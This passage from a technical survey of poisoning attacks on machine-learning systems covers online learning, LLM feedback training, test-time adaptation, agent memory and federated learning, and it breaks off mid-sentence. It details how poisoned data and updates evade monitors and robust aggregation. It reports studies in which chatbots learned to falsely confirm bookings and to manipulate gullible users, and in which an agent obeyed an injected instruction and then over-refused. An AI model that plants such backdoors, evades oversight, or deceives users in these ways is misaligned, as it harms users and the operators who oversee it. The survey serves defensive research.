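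Learners with a rapidly falling learning rate were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples determined most of the result. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest predicting with an average of the model's versions from step $t/2$ to step $t$, though they did not test this. In the one-number example with a constant learning rate, a burst at the end of 400 inputs would move this average by about 2% at first and by less than 5% when the effect later peaked. But the average also responds slowly to genuine changes in the data, and models are usually updated at every input so that they can respond quickly.

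Other defences are hard to rank in general. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when four standard defences resist rapid poisoning by a powerful attacker and when they fail. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was, so an operator can't assume that a defence tested on one task will protect another.

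A real attacker would not know the future of the stream. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that this matters less than one might hope. They treated the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system over time. At each step the attacker sees the current model $w_t$ and the next honest example $x_t$, and replaces it with an altered example $a_t$. The attacker tries to minimise

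$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[\lambda\, c_{\text{goal}}(w_t) + c_{\text{change}}(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

The first cost measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how heavily the attacker altered the example. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later costs count slightly less. The attacker can't know which examples will come next, so it samples from those seen so far to plan up to 100 steps ahead. It carries out only the first step and then plans again.

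In a small test with two cluster centres, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack, which minimised only the current step's cost. A planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, almost matching the 1,256 of an attacker who knew the whole data stream. On real data, planning 80 steps ahead matched the attacker who knew the whole stream in all seven tasks where Zhang and colleagues could run the computation. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack in any of the ten tasks.

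The planner made large changes to the examples early, after which small ones were enough to hold the model in place. An operator who starts monitoring late would see only the small changes. But this attacker can rewrite every example before the model trains on it, whereas an ordinary user can only add their own. The attacked models, logistic regression and clustering, were also far simpler than a neural network.

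### Poison that leaves accuracy intact

An operator who can't inspect a batch may instead watch the model's accuracy and halt training if it drops. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to get past this kind of monitor. It relies on how one training step changes the error on a set of test examples:

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} - \eta\; g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{batch}}$$

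Here $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the test error and $g_{\text{batch}}$ is the gradient on the next training batch. Their product is positive when they point in similar directions, as they usually do in an unpoisoned model, so learning from the batch also reduces the test error. The attacker adjusts the parameters over many small steps until the product for one chosen batch is strongly negative, while keeping $L_{\text{before}}$ almost unchanged. When the model trains on that batch, a single update sharply raises the test error, even if the batch contains no poisoned data.

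Pang and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. They simulated federated learning, where the attacker writes the updates directly, and online learning, where the attacker can only make slight changes to images.

| Setting | Accuracy before the final step | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, poisoned final batch, no preparation | 83.4% | 72.1% |
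| Federated, 1,000 steps of preparation, honest final batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |
| Online, poisoned final batch, no preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online, preparation and poisoned final batch | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Online, the same approach with 10% of examples altered | 81.4% | 75.1% |

The paper's headline result, the fall from 82% to 28%, comes from the federated simulation, so it is a poor estimate of the damage users could do by supplying data to an online learner. The largest loss in the main online tests was about 12 points, and losses of that size appeared only when the attacker altered at least 60% of the images. Even with 10% altered, the last step lowered accuracy by about six points, from a level only two points below normal. In all of these tests the attacker could read the model's current parameters, which users of a hosted service normally can't.

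Limiting the size of each update helps, but Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* that it slows learning from clean data and can miss poisoning done in small steps. They instead compared the current model's outputs with those of an older version. The attacker tunes each poisoned image to the current model, so the older version should respond to it differently. In their CIFAR-10 simulation, the two versions' outputs differed more for poisoned images than for clean ones, and this contrast was clearer when they used still older versions.

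This gives an operator something to compare a single example with when there is no batch. It requires keeping old versions of the model, which is sensible anyway. The signal may be weaker against malicious users who can't see the parameters, because they can't tune their poison to the current version.

### When false rewards can steer a learner

More recent theory covers models that learn from rewards as they act. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, asked when an attacker can steer such a model by changing the rewards it receives, while keeping the total amount of tampering growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

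Suppose the learner chooses between two actions and predicts their rewards as $0.5\theta$ and $\theta$. The true value of $\theta$ is 0.8, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. The attacker wants the learner to choose the first action. To keep the total change to the rewards small, the attacker has to leave the first action's reward alone, because a successful attack makes the learner choose that action almost every time, and even small changes would add up. But a reward of 0.4 for the first action implies that $\theta$ is 0.8, so the learner still predicts a higher reward for the second action and the attack fails.

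If the learner estimates the two rewards separately, the attacker can report 0.3 whenever the learner tries the second action. The learner soon stops trying it, so the attacker has very little left to change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generalise this into a test that searches for a false reward function that makes the attacker's preferred actions the best choice without changing the rewards for those actions. If no such function exists, the attacker has to increase the amount of tampering in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the learner has no special defences.

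The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions between states are linear in a fixed set of features. For neural networks, the researchers fitted linear approximations. These distinguished easy targets from hard ones in their experiments but provide no guarantee for the original system. A large model can learn to value very different outputs almost independently, so it is probably closer to the vulnerable case.

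### Microsoft's Tay

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of a model that users poisoned in real time. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft first said that some users had made a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills," as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a blog post, writing that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack."

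Neither statement identified the vulnerability or said that the attack had changed the model's parameters. The belief that the attack changed them comes partly from Microsoft's marketing. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The day after the launch, Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called the bot an experiment in "real-time machine learning."

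Users had also discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they typed after the words "repeat after me." Many of the worst posts came from this command, which required no learning. Tay made other offensive replies without it, but those could have come from its original training data or from the conversation so far. Microsoft has not published the evidence needed to tell whether Tay had learned them from users. The incident is good evidence that people will organise to abuse a public chatbot within hours, but it doesn't show that their messages changed Tay's parameters.

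### Learning during a conversation

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning makes a chatbot easier to abuse. They ran four open-weight language models with learning switched on and off, keeping the user's messages identical in both conditions. Every session ended with a harmful request. They used test-time learning, in which the model trains on each user message as it arrives. The updates change only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model.

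On average, the models complied with 34% of the harmful requests with updates off and 47% with updates on. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each final request and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied, turning updates on raised the success rate from 44% to 66%. Much of the risk existed without learning, but learning increased it in all four models. An existing detector of unsafe updates missed every successful attack on the one model where the researchers tried it.

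In this design, the attacker supplies all the training data, but the poison affects only their own conversation and disappears when the service discards the adapter at the end of the session. If users shared the adapter, one person's messages could change the answers that others receive, and the change would persist until later training undid it. The attacker could also return on other days or use several accounts. Feng and colleagues did not test a shared adapter, so it is unknown how far the harm would spread between users.

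Sharing also dilutes each person's influence. In the one-number example, an attacker who sends 1% of evenly mixed traffic moves the estimate by only 1%. But ten messages in a row during a quiet hour still move it by 65%. An adapter shared by a small team may be an especially attractive target, since one member can supply much of the data and harm the others. Giving each user a separate adapter avoids this risk, but then the model can't use what it learns from one user to help another.

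Stored rules can cause the same problem even if the parameters never change. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested a defence that writes a new security rule after each attack it observes and applies the rule in later sessions. They hid an instruction in content that an AI agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent followed the instruction. The defence correctly detected the attack, but the rule it wrote was so broad that the agent also began refusing legitimate requests to add or invite people.

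After this single episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 such requests, compared with 50 of 50 without the poison. In a second set of runs, it completed 52%. Unrelated tasks were unaffected and the defence still blocked the original attack, so a test of only those two things would have missed the problem. The rule stayed in memory through later harmless use, although its effect weakened. The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, and three of the newer models that Noor and Jiang tried did not.

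## Screening feedback before training on it

Before each training run, an operator decides who may contribute feedback, how much weight each account gets, which items to drop and which claims need outside evidence. Each choice can make poisoning harder, but it also discards some honest feedback.

### What it costs to submit 100 ratings

Suppose an attacker needs 100 poisoned ratings, the number that worked in Hilel and colleagues' financial-news test, and the operator accepts at most five ratings a week from each account. Twenty accounts can then supply them in one week. If the attacker needs $N$ ratings, each account may submit $r$ a week and the attacker can wait $W$ weeks, the number of accounts required is

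$$A = \frac{N}{rW}$$

Five accounts are enough for an attacker who can spend four weeks submitting feedback within the per-account limit. The limit stops an attacker with one account and one afternoon, but only slows down a patient one. Most honest users would hardly notice it, although the operator loses much of the feedback from its most active raters.

The table adds further rules to the weekly limit. The prices and waiting periods are invented for illustration.

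| Rules | Attacker in a hurry | Attacker who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Five ratings a week | 20 accounts, 7 days | 5 accounts, 28 days |
| Five a week, accounts at least 30 days old | 20 accounts, 37 days | 5 accounts, 58 days |
| Five a week, $20 monthly subscription | 20 accounts, 7 days, $400 | 5 accounts, 28 days, $100 |
| Subscription, and one rating per topic a week | 100 accounts, 7 days, $2,000 | 25 accounts, 28 days, $500 |

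A minimum account age delays only the first attack, because the same accounts can submit another 100 ratings a week later. It helps most against a false claim that must spread by a certain date, such as a rumour before a company reports its earnings. Attackers can get around it by opening accounts in advance or buying old ones. The operator also loses feedback from new users, who may run into problems that regular users have learned to avoid.

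A $400 bill would deter a prankster, but probably not a criminal group that wants insecure code in other companies' software. Restricting feedback to subscribers also means the model learns only the preferences of people who pay.

The topic limit raises the attacker's cost fivefold because changing answers about one subject requires submitting ratings about that subject. Among honest users, it most affects specialists, such as a nurse who rates many medical answers. An attacker can try to evade the limit by wording prompts so that the operator's software files them under different topics. If the limit were one rating per topic a month, instead of being counted by the week, the attacker would need 100 accounts and $2,000 even over four weeks, so spreading out the attack would no longer save money.

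The operator can also cap the number of ratings used for each topic, for example by training on 50 chosen at random. If a popular topic receives 1,000 honest ratings and 100 poisoned ones, about five of the 50 will be poisoned. If a rare topic receives the same 100 poisoned ratings but only 20 honest ones, about 42 of the 50 will be poisoned.

All these sums count accounts, and one person can hold many. The less another account costs, the less the limits constrain an attacker, so it makes sense to count accounts that share a payment card or device as one. A company that removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, has to apply the limits before removing the IDs.

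### Removing outliers

Next, the operator can drop items that look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters. Each filter scores every training example by how anomalous it is and discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class. In the table, $x$ is an example's list of features, such as its word counts, and $\mu_y$ is the average of all examples with label $y$.

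| Filter | What it scores | How poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$, the distance from the class average | The attacker searches only among points inside the cut-off |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages | The same restricted search |
| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | Many similar poisoned points make the model fit them |
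| Subspace | How much of the example lies outside the main directions of variation | Many similar points create a main direction of their own |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest example | Six or more near-copies are close to one another |

The first two filters are hard to shift because they rely on class averages, which a few points barely change. The attacker instead treats the cut-off as a constraint and looks for the most damaging points that satisfy it. The other three filters compare each example with the rest of the data, so poisoned points can make one another look normal. Placing these points close together doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers with two classes, and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct points repeated many times can have any effect that a more varied set of the same size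 can. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. For the spam classifier, the poisoned data amounted to about 124 messages. One version of the attack took 27 seconds to compute poison that raised the error to 17%.

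The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which an ordinary user does not. The classifiers were linear, and some of the poisoned messages might have looked like nonsense to a human reader. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so outlier removal does stop attackers who ignore it, but this success isn't evidence that it would stop one who plans around it.

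A filter that always drops the most unusual 5% of feedback will drop only honest feedback when nobody is attacking. For a chatbot, this would tend to be ratings from people who write in a less common language or ask about rare subjects. Honest feedback is already scarce in these areas, so the filter could make the chatbot easier to poison there.

### Testing an item's effect on held-out data

An operator can test an item more directly by training the model with and without it and comparing the error on trusted examples kept out of training. For 10,000 ratings this would take 10,000 extra training runs, so an operator would normally estimate the effect with the approximation that Pang and colleagues' attack relies on, which takes the dot product of the gradients on the item and on the trusted examples. If the product is negative, training on the item is likely to raise the error on the trusted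 examples, so the operator drops it.

This test should work against poison that does broad damage, such as the emails stuffed with a whole dictionary in the SpamBayes attack. It is much weaker against a targeted attack, because if the trusted examples contain nothing about the attacker's subject, the product is close to zero and the item passes. The test can also reject honest items that correct the model where the trusted examples are out of date.

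*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, October 2026) shows how serious the first problem can be. The researchers trained small language models on a stream of short factual claims. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, which the model could not have known, and, in the main setting, 171 lies. Some lies contradicted real facts the model knew, and others were about invented people. After each batch of 16 claims, the system tested the model on 200 unrelated facts and undid the whole batch if the model had become worse on them.

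Metales and Grabenheinrich built this test as their main safety check, but it did not filter out lies. In one set of runs, a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time approved each claim before training. Adding the test undid about 38 batches per run and reduced the share of true new facts learned from 67% to 40%, yet lies still made up 14.7% of the claims used for training, compared with 15.3% without it. A lie about one fact barely affects the answers to unrelated questions, so the test mostly slowed learning. They did not try questions closely related to each incoming claim, which might work better.

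### Screening text or measuring the model

The same weakness appeared in the test-time learning experiments, where a chatbot trained on each user message during a conversation. Feng and colleagues compared checking the incoming text with checking the changed model. The text check used Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, to read each message and ended the session at the first one flagged as unsafe. It flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final harmful request.

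The second check used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It raised an alarm if the updates consistently lowered the perplexity of the answers in 100 fixed pairs of harmful requests and answers. On Qwen3-8B, the only model tested, it flagged none of the 73 successful attacks. The attacks had mainly made the model more willing to answer one particular request, which had little consistent effect on the other pairs. A variant that measured each update separately flagged 80% of attack conversations, but also 81% of ordinary ones.

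These results favour checking the text, with two reservations. Feng and colleagues did not report how often the text classifier raises false alarms on honest users. The first alarm also came, on average, between the sixth and seventh messages, after the model had already trained on five or six. That doesn't matter if the service discards the adapter when it ends the session, but if users share an adapter, the operator would also have to undo the earlier updates.

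An attacker could avoid the classifier by leaving openly harmful content out of the earlier messages. Feng and colleagues tried two multi-turn attacks of this kind, though not against the classifier, and found that they were not consistently more effective on a model that was learning than on one with updates off. For this type of attack, text mild enough to pass the classifier may also teach the model too little to help the attacker. This limitation offers little protection against false facts, because a polite lie about interest rates contains nothing that a safety classifier is trained to flag.

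### Asking for evidence

To stop false facts, the operator has to check whether claims are true. Some learning systems instead choose the inputs that are most surprising to the model, on the theory that these contain the most new information. But a false claim about a known fact is also surprising, almost by definition, and in Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiments such a learner absorbed 84% to 93% of the lies it received.

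They tested three better checks. In the first, a separate language model judges whether each claim is true. The second compares the claim $c$ with the answer $\hat{y}$ that the original model, before any user taught it anything, would have given:

$$g(c) = s(c) - s(\hat{y})$$

The function $s$ is the average negative log-probability per token. The system holds back a claim if $g$ is at least 6, which means the claim's tokens are on average at least about 400 times less likely than those of the model's own answer. The third check, an evidence route, accepts a held-back claim if a trusted source gives the same value.

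The experiment also included 100 legitimate updates to test how much screening harmed honest users. These updates were true in the experiment's world but contradicted the model's existing knowledge. The results below are for a simulated judge with 90% accuracy and trusted sources for half the true claims.

| Checks | Legitimate updates learned | Other new facts learned | Lies about known facts believed | Lies per 1,000 claims trained on |
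|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Judge and comparison with the original model | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| Both, with the evidence route | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |

The comparison with the original model reduced the number of lies believed, but it also blocked about three quarters of legitimate updates, because true news can also contradict old knowledge. It did not help against lies about invented people, since the model had no beliefs about them to contradict. An attacker with a copy of the model can also calculate $g$ for many lies and submit only those that pass. With a real judge, phi4, this raised each submitted lie's chance of passing both checks from 2.6% to 11.5%.

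The evidence route depends on sources that the attacker can't plant. When Metales and Grabenheinrich planted matching sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the rate rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 claims. With sources for 30% of these lies, it rose to 65, worse than the 41 for the judge alone. Accepting any web page as evidence would therefore be risky, because an attacker who can submit false feedback can usually publish a web page too.

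Real judges were stricter than the simulated one. Phi4 accepted 99% of new facts that came with a source and none that came without one. It also rejected 70% of legitimate updates that had a source, even though it was told the source was correct. An operator who relies on such a judge would stop most lies, but would also lose nearly everything users know but can't document. The tests used short factual claims and models with at most three billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

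The origin of information also matters when an agent stores its experience in memory without changing its parameters. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that plant entries in an agent's memory. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept every entry. The success rate stayed high when a filter selected entries only for usefulness, because attackers write poisoned entries to look useful. Adding a penalty for entries of doubtful origin reduced the rate to zero.

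### Honest feedback that rewards manipulation

All these filters are designed to detect people who are trying to deceive the operator. They will miss a sincere user who upvotes an answer because it was flattering or because they don't yet know it was false, and training on that feedback still makes such answers more likely.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They generated about 128,000 opening situations in which people sought support with a personal problem, booked a trip or table, asked whether to do something risky, or discussed politics. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated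 sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the method used in most of Hilel and colleagues' experiments, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking tests, the reservation system always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, which earned a better rating than admitting the failure.

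At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the personal-support test more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user and learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations, the profiles both described a restaurant owner with anger problems and differed only in his character traits. The chatbot advised the independent owner to explore the causes of his anger, but told the owner who trusted it completely to yell at his staff and family more often.

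The profiles in that test openly described some users as gullible, which made those users easy to identify. But in follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the chatbot also learned to identify them by an arbitrary trait, preferring red to blue. When it had to identify them from the conversation alone, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

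Account limits do not stop real users from poisoning the feedback while staying within their quotas. If a service has a million users who each submit five ratings a week, 2% of them supply 100,000 ratings a week. Their accounts may be years old and paid up.

Filtering the conversations helped only partly. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before training. In the booking tests, filtering could stop the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the personal-support and political tests, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Adding standard safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on general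 tests for flattery and toxic language, which could give an operator false confidence.

The experiments had no real users, and a booking system that always fails is a harsh test, so the results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but not how often it happens in real products. Where possible, an operator should check the outcome as well as the rating. A service can check its own records to see whether a booking exists and discard a thumbs-up for a false confirmation, without asking another model to judge the conversation. But the records won't show that the chatbot talked someone out of a trip they wanted.

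## Poisoning through client updates in federated learning

An operator can read feedback and screen it before training. A federated server receives updates without the examples behind them, so it can't check whether a claim is true or a booking exists. It can check only the updates themselves, which are long lists of numbers, and with secure aggregation it receives only the sum of the clients' updates.

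A client also has more control than a user who submits ratings. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who takes over a phone can choose its training data, change the learning rate and the number of training passes, edit the finished parameters before sending them, and change tactics from round to round. The attacker cannot control the server's combining rule or the other clients' training.

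### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

If a hacked phone runs the normal training program on mislabelled photos, averaging its update with those from other phones dilutes the effect. An attacker can avoid this dilution by editing the update itself. In a simulation with about 83,000 Reddit users, Bagdasaryan and colleagues taught a word-prediction model to finish certain sentences with a chosen word. An attacker who edited updates needed 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, to reach an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who only poisoned data needed 2.5%, or about 2,000. The paper's introduction gives 400 instead of 2,000, so editing updates reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of either 50 or 250. In an image test, editing updates from 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

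Data poisoning is easier to carry out because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the training software. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PoiCGAN* that this makes it the more practical threat, and they built a stronger attack on factory inspection systems. They trained an image generator on deliberately mismatched images and labels so that it produces pictures of one class labelled as another. The average attack success rate was 83.97% higher than for older attacks, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. Many operators would notice a fall near the top of that range.

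An operator who notices a fall in overall accuracy can exclude clients and retrain, so an attacker who wants the poisoned model to reach users has reason to prefer a backdoor.

### Replacing the shared model

A client that can send any numbers can try to choose the next shared model outright. Suppose client $m$ wants the shared parameters to become $w^*$. Putting $w^*$ into the FedAvg formula and solving for the client's own update gives

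$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{n_m}\left[(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq m}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k\right]$$

The attacker takes the change it wants, subtracts what the other clients will contribute, and multiplies the result to cancel the averaging.

Suppose ten equally weighted clients train a model with one parameter. Nine are honest and send updates of +0.01 each. The attacker controls the tenth and wants the average update to be −0.5. The ten updates must add up to −5, so the attacker sends −5.09.

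The attacker usually can't see the honest updates, but this hardly matters. If it ignores them and sends −5, the average is −0.491. When a model has nearly finished training, honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the attacker can drop the sum:

$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{n}{n_m}\,(w^* - w_t)$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. To obtain $w^*$, the attacker trains the current shared model on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples, so that it still performs its normal task. An attacker who doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it each round until the backdoor appears.

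"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tested the attack on two tasks. The image classifier had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The word-prediction model had 100 clients per round, and one goal was to make it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious."

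One malicious client in a single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in both tasks, without reducing accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning in a single round failed. One update could also plant ten word-prediction backdoors, each with at least 90% accuracy, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The backdoors then faded as honest training continued. The green-car backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one, perhaps because green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' photos. In the image model, the backdoor weakened after the attack and then partly recovered without further poisoning, so an operator who sees a backdoor fade can't assume it is gone. Attacks on a nearly finished model lasted much longer than attacks early in training, which wore off quickly.

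The image results are limited because only the attacker had training photos with the chosen feature, and the test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photos. The attack also needs an unusually large update. In the ten-client example, the attacker's update of −5.09 is 509 times the size of an honest one. If the server limited the size of every update to 0.01, the average would be +0.008, close to the honest value.

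Attackers can plan for such checks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a second term to the attacker's training error:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term measures errors on the normal and backdoor examples, and the second measures how anomalous the update would appear under the server's checks. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. The method assumes that the attacker knows how the server detects anomalies.

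### Hiding within the normal spread

Honest clients have different data, so their updates differ. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, hid malicious updates within this variation. Their attacker estimates the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ from the clients it controls. These clients all then send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with $z$ small enough to look normal.

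Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and the server takes the median of the 50 values for each parameter. If two honest clients send larger values than the attacker, the attacker's 24 identical values fill the middle of the ranking and become the median. Baruch and colleagues place the attacker's values $z$ standard deviations above the average. They set $z = 1.75$ because two clients are 4% of 50, and 4% of a normal distribution lies above that point. But only 26 of the clients are honest, so on average one of them would send a value that high. For an average of two, $z$ should be about 1.4. The experiments mostly used values below 1.75 anyway.

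Shifts of one standard deviation add up over many parameters. If $d$ parameters vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical honest update lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the average. A malicious update that shifts every parameter by $\sigma$ lies at that same distance, so its distance looks normal. But honest updates vary by only about $\sigma$ in the direction of this combined shift. With a million parameters, the malicious update therefore goes about 1,000 times as far in that direction as a typical honest one.

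Baruch and colleagues trained image classifiers with 51 clients. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 model, with accuracy losses given relative to the 59.6% accuracy it reached without an attack.

| Combining rule | Accuracy lost with 20% malicious clients, $z = 1$ | Backdoor success with 24% malicious clients, $z = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean, which discards extreme values | 45% | 80.7% |
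| Bulyan, which selects updates and then trims | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours | 66% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the small malicious changes, while the protective rules could select them. But it is still vulnerable to model replacement and to larger changes, which let a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier succeed 100% of the time. The clients in these tests all drew on similar data, so an attacker could predict honest updates more easily than on real phones.

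Later attackers searched for the largest change they could hide. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* treats the choice of a malicious update as an optimisation problem and reports large increases in error under four rules for combining client updates that researchers had considered robust. But *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports that the attack has no noticeable effect if the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses.

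Their own attack, Min-Max, doesn't need that information. The attacker averages some honest updates and picks a harmful direction, such as the reverse of that average. The attacker then moves as far as possible in that direction while limiting the greatest distance to any honest update. In a CIFAR-10 test where attackers couldn't see other clients' updates, this kind of attack lowered accuracy by 44.5%, compared with 30.0% for Baruch and colleagues' attack.

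Both attacks remain standard tests for new defences. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) compressed each update and measured the distortion, looking for traces that ordinary distance checks miss. With nine of 25 clients malicious, their method had the highest accuracy in only seven of 18 tests, but it came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the other 11.

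### Backdoors on rare inputs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoors faded faster when honest clients had similar examples, so an attacker can do better by choosing inputs that hardly anyone else has. Suppose a model computes the score

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_2$ is 1 for a rare kind of input and 0 for everything else. Changing $w_2$ has no effect on ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests won't detect it. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so honest clients without the rare input won't change it back either.

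In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors of this kind. They taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, although the original dataset has no pictures of that airline's planes. They taught another model to read the digit 7 as a 1 when it appeared in the handwriting of old Swedish church records, and a third model to rate positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

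The attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of all clients were malicious. Data poisoning alone was often enough, because few of the honest clients' examples contradicted the poisoned ones. The attack was most effective when the attacker trained on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. Giving half the rare examples to honest clients, with correct labels, weakened the attack, but it remained fairly strong.

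In a more powerful version, the attacker keeps its update close to the shared model by repeatedly pulling its parameters back to within a fixed distance of the shared ones during training. With a well-chosen distance, this got past all the defences that Wang and colleagues tried. Krum sometimes helped the attack by choosing the poisoned update and discarding the honest ones.

When Krum did block the simpler attack, it also never selected updates from ten honest clients that had correctly labelled Southwest photos. Updates from an honest client with rare data can look much like an attacker's.

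Wang and colleagues also proved that if small changes to an input can fool a network, then under certain mathematical conditions a small change to its weights can plant a backdoor. They proved that checking whether a network matches a reference function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases, though an operator may still find a particular backdoor.

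### Backdoors that survive later training

Honest clients overwrite a backdoor when they change the parameters it uses. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by avoiding the parameters that honest clients change most. The attacker finds these by comparing two successive versions of the shared model, then sets its own gradient to zero for the top few per cent and trains the backdoor using the rest. Honest updates concentrate most of their change in a small number of parameters, so many remain for the backdoor.

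In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The poisoned model suggested a racist sentence after a word for a skin colour. One malicious client took part in each of 80 rounds and then stopped. They counted how many rounds passed before the backdoor's accuracy fell below 50%.

| Length of trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
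|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

Neurotoxin's advantage over the ordinary backdoor was greatest for the one-word trigger, which honest users type most often. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, the attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 without it. The server limited the length of every update in all these tests. When it also added a little random noise to the model, Neurotoxin's lifespan in one test fell from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13.

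These lifespans may be short in calendar time. Google's earlier keyboard system ran about 79 rounds a day, and at that pace 122 rounds would take about a day and a half. But if a company stops training and releases the final model, a backdoor planted in the last 122 rounds could stay on users' phones until the next release.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Attacks that hide within the normal variation among client updates usually rely on malicious clients sharing information and sending matching updates. On a large network of phones, this would require a botnet. If an attack needs 20% of a million phones, the attacker has to keep 200,000 devices in contact without anyone noticing the traffic.

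Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed the need for communication. In their scenario, malware infects many phones and each one then works alone. The infected phone trains normally and obtains its complete set of parameters, $\phi$. It then sends

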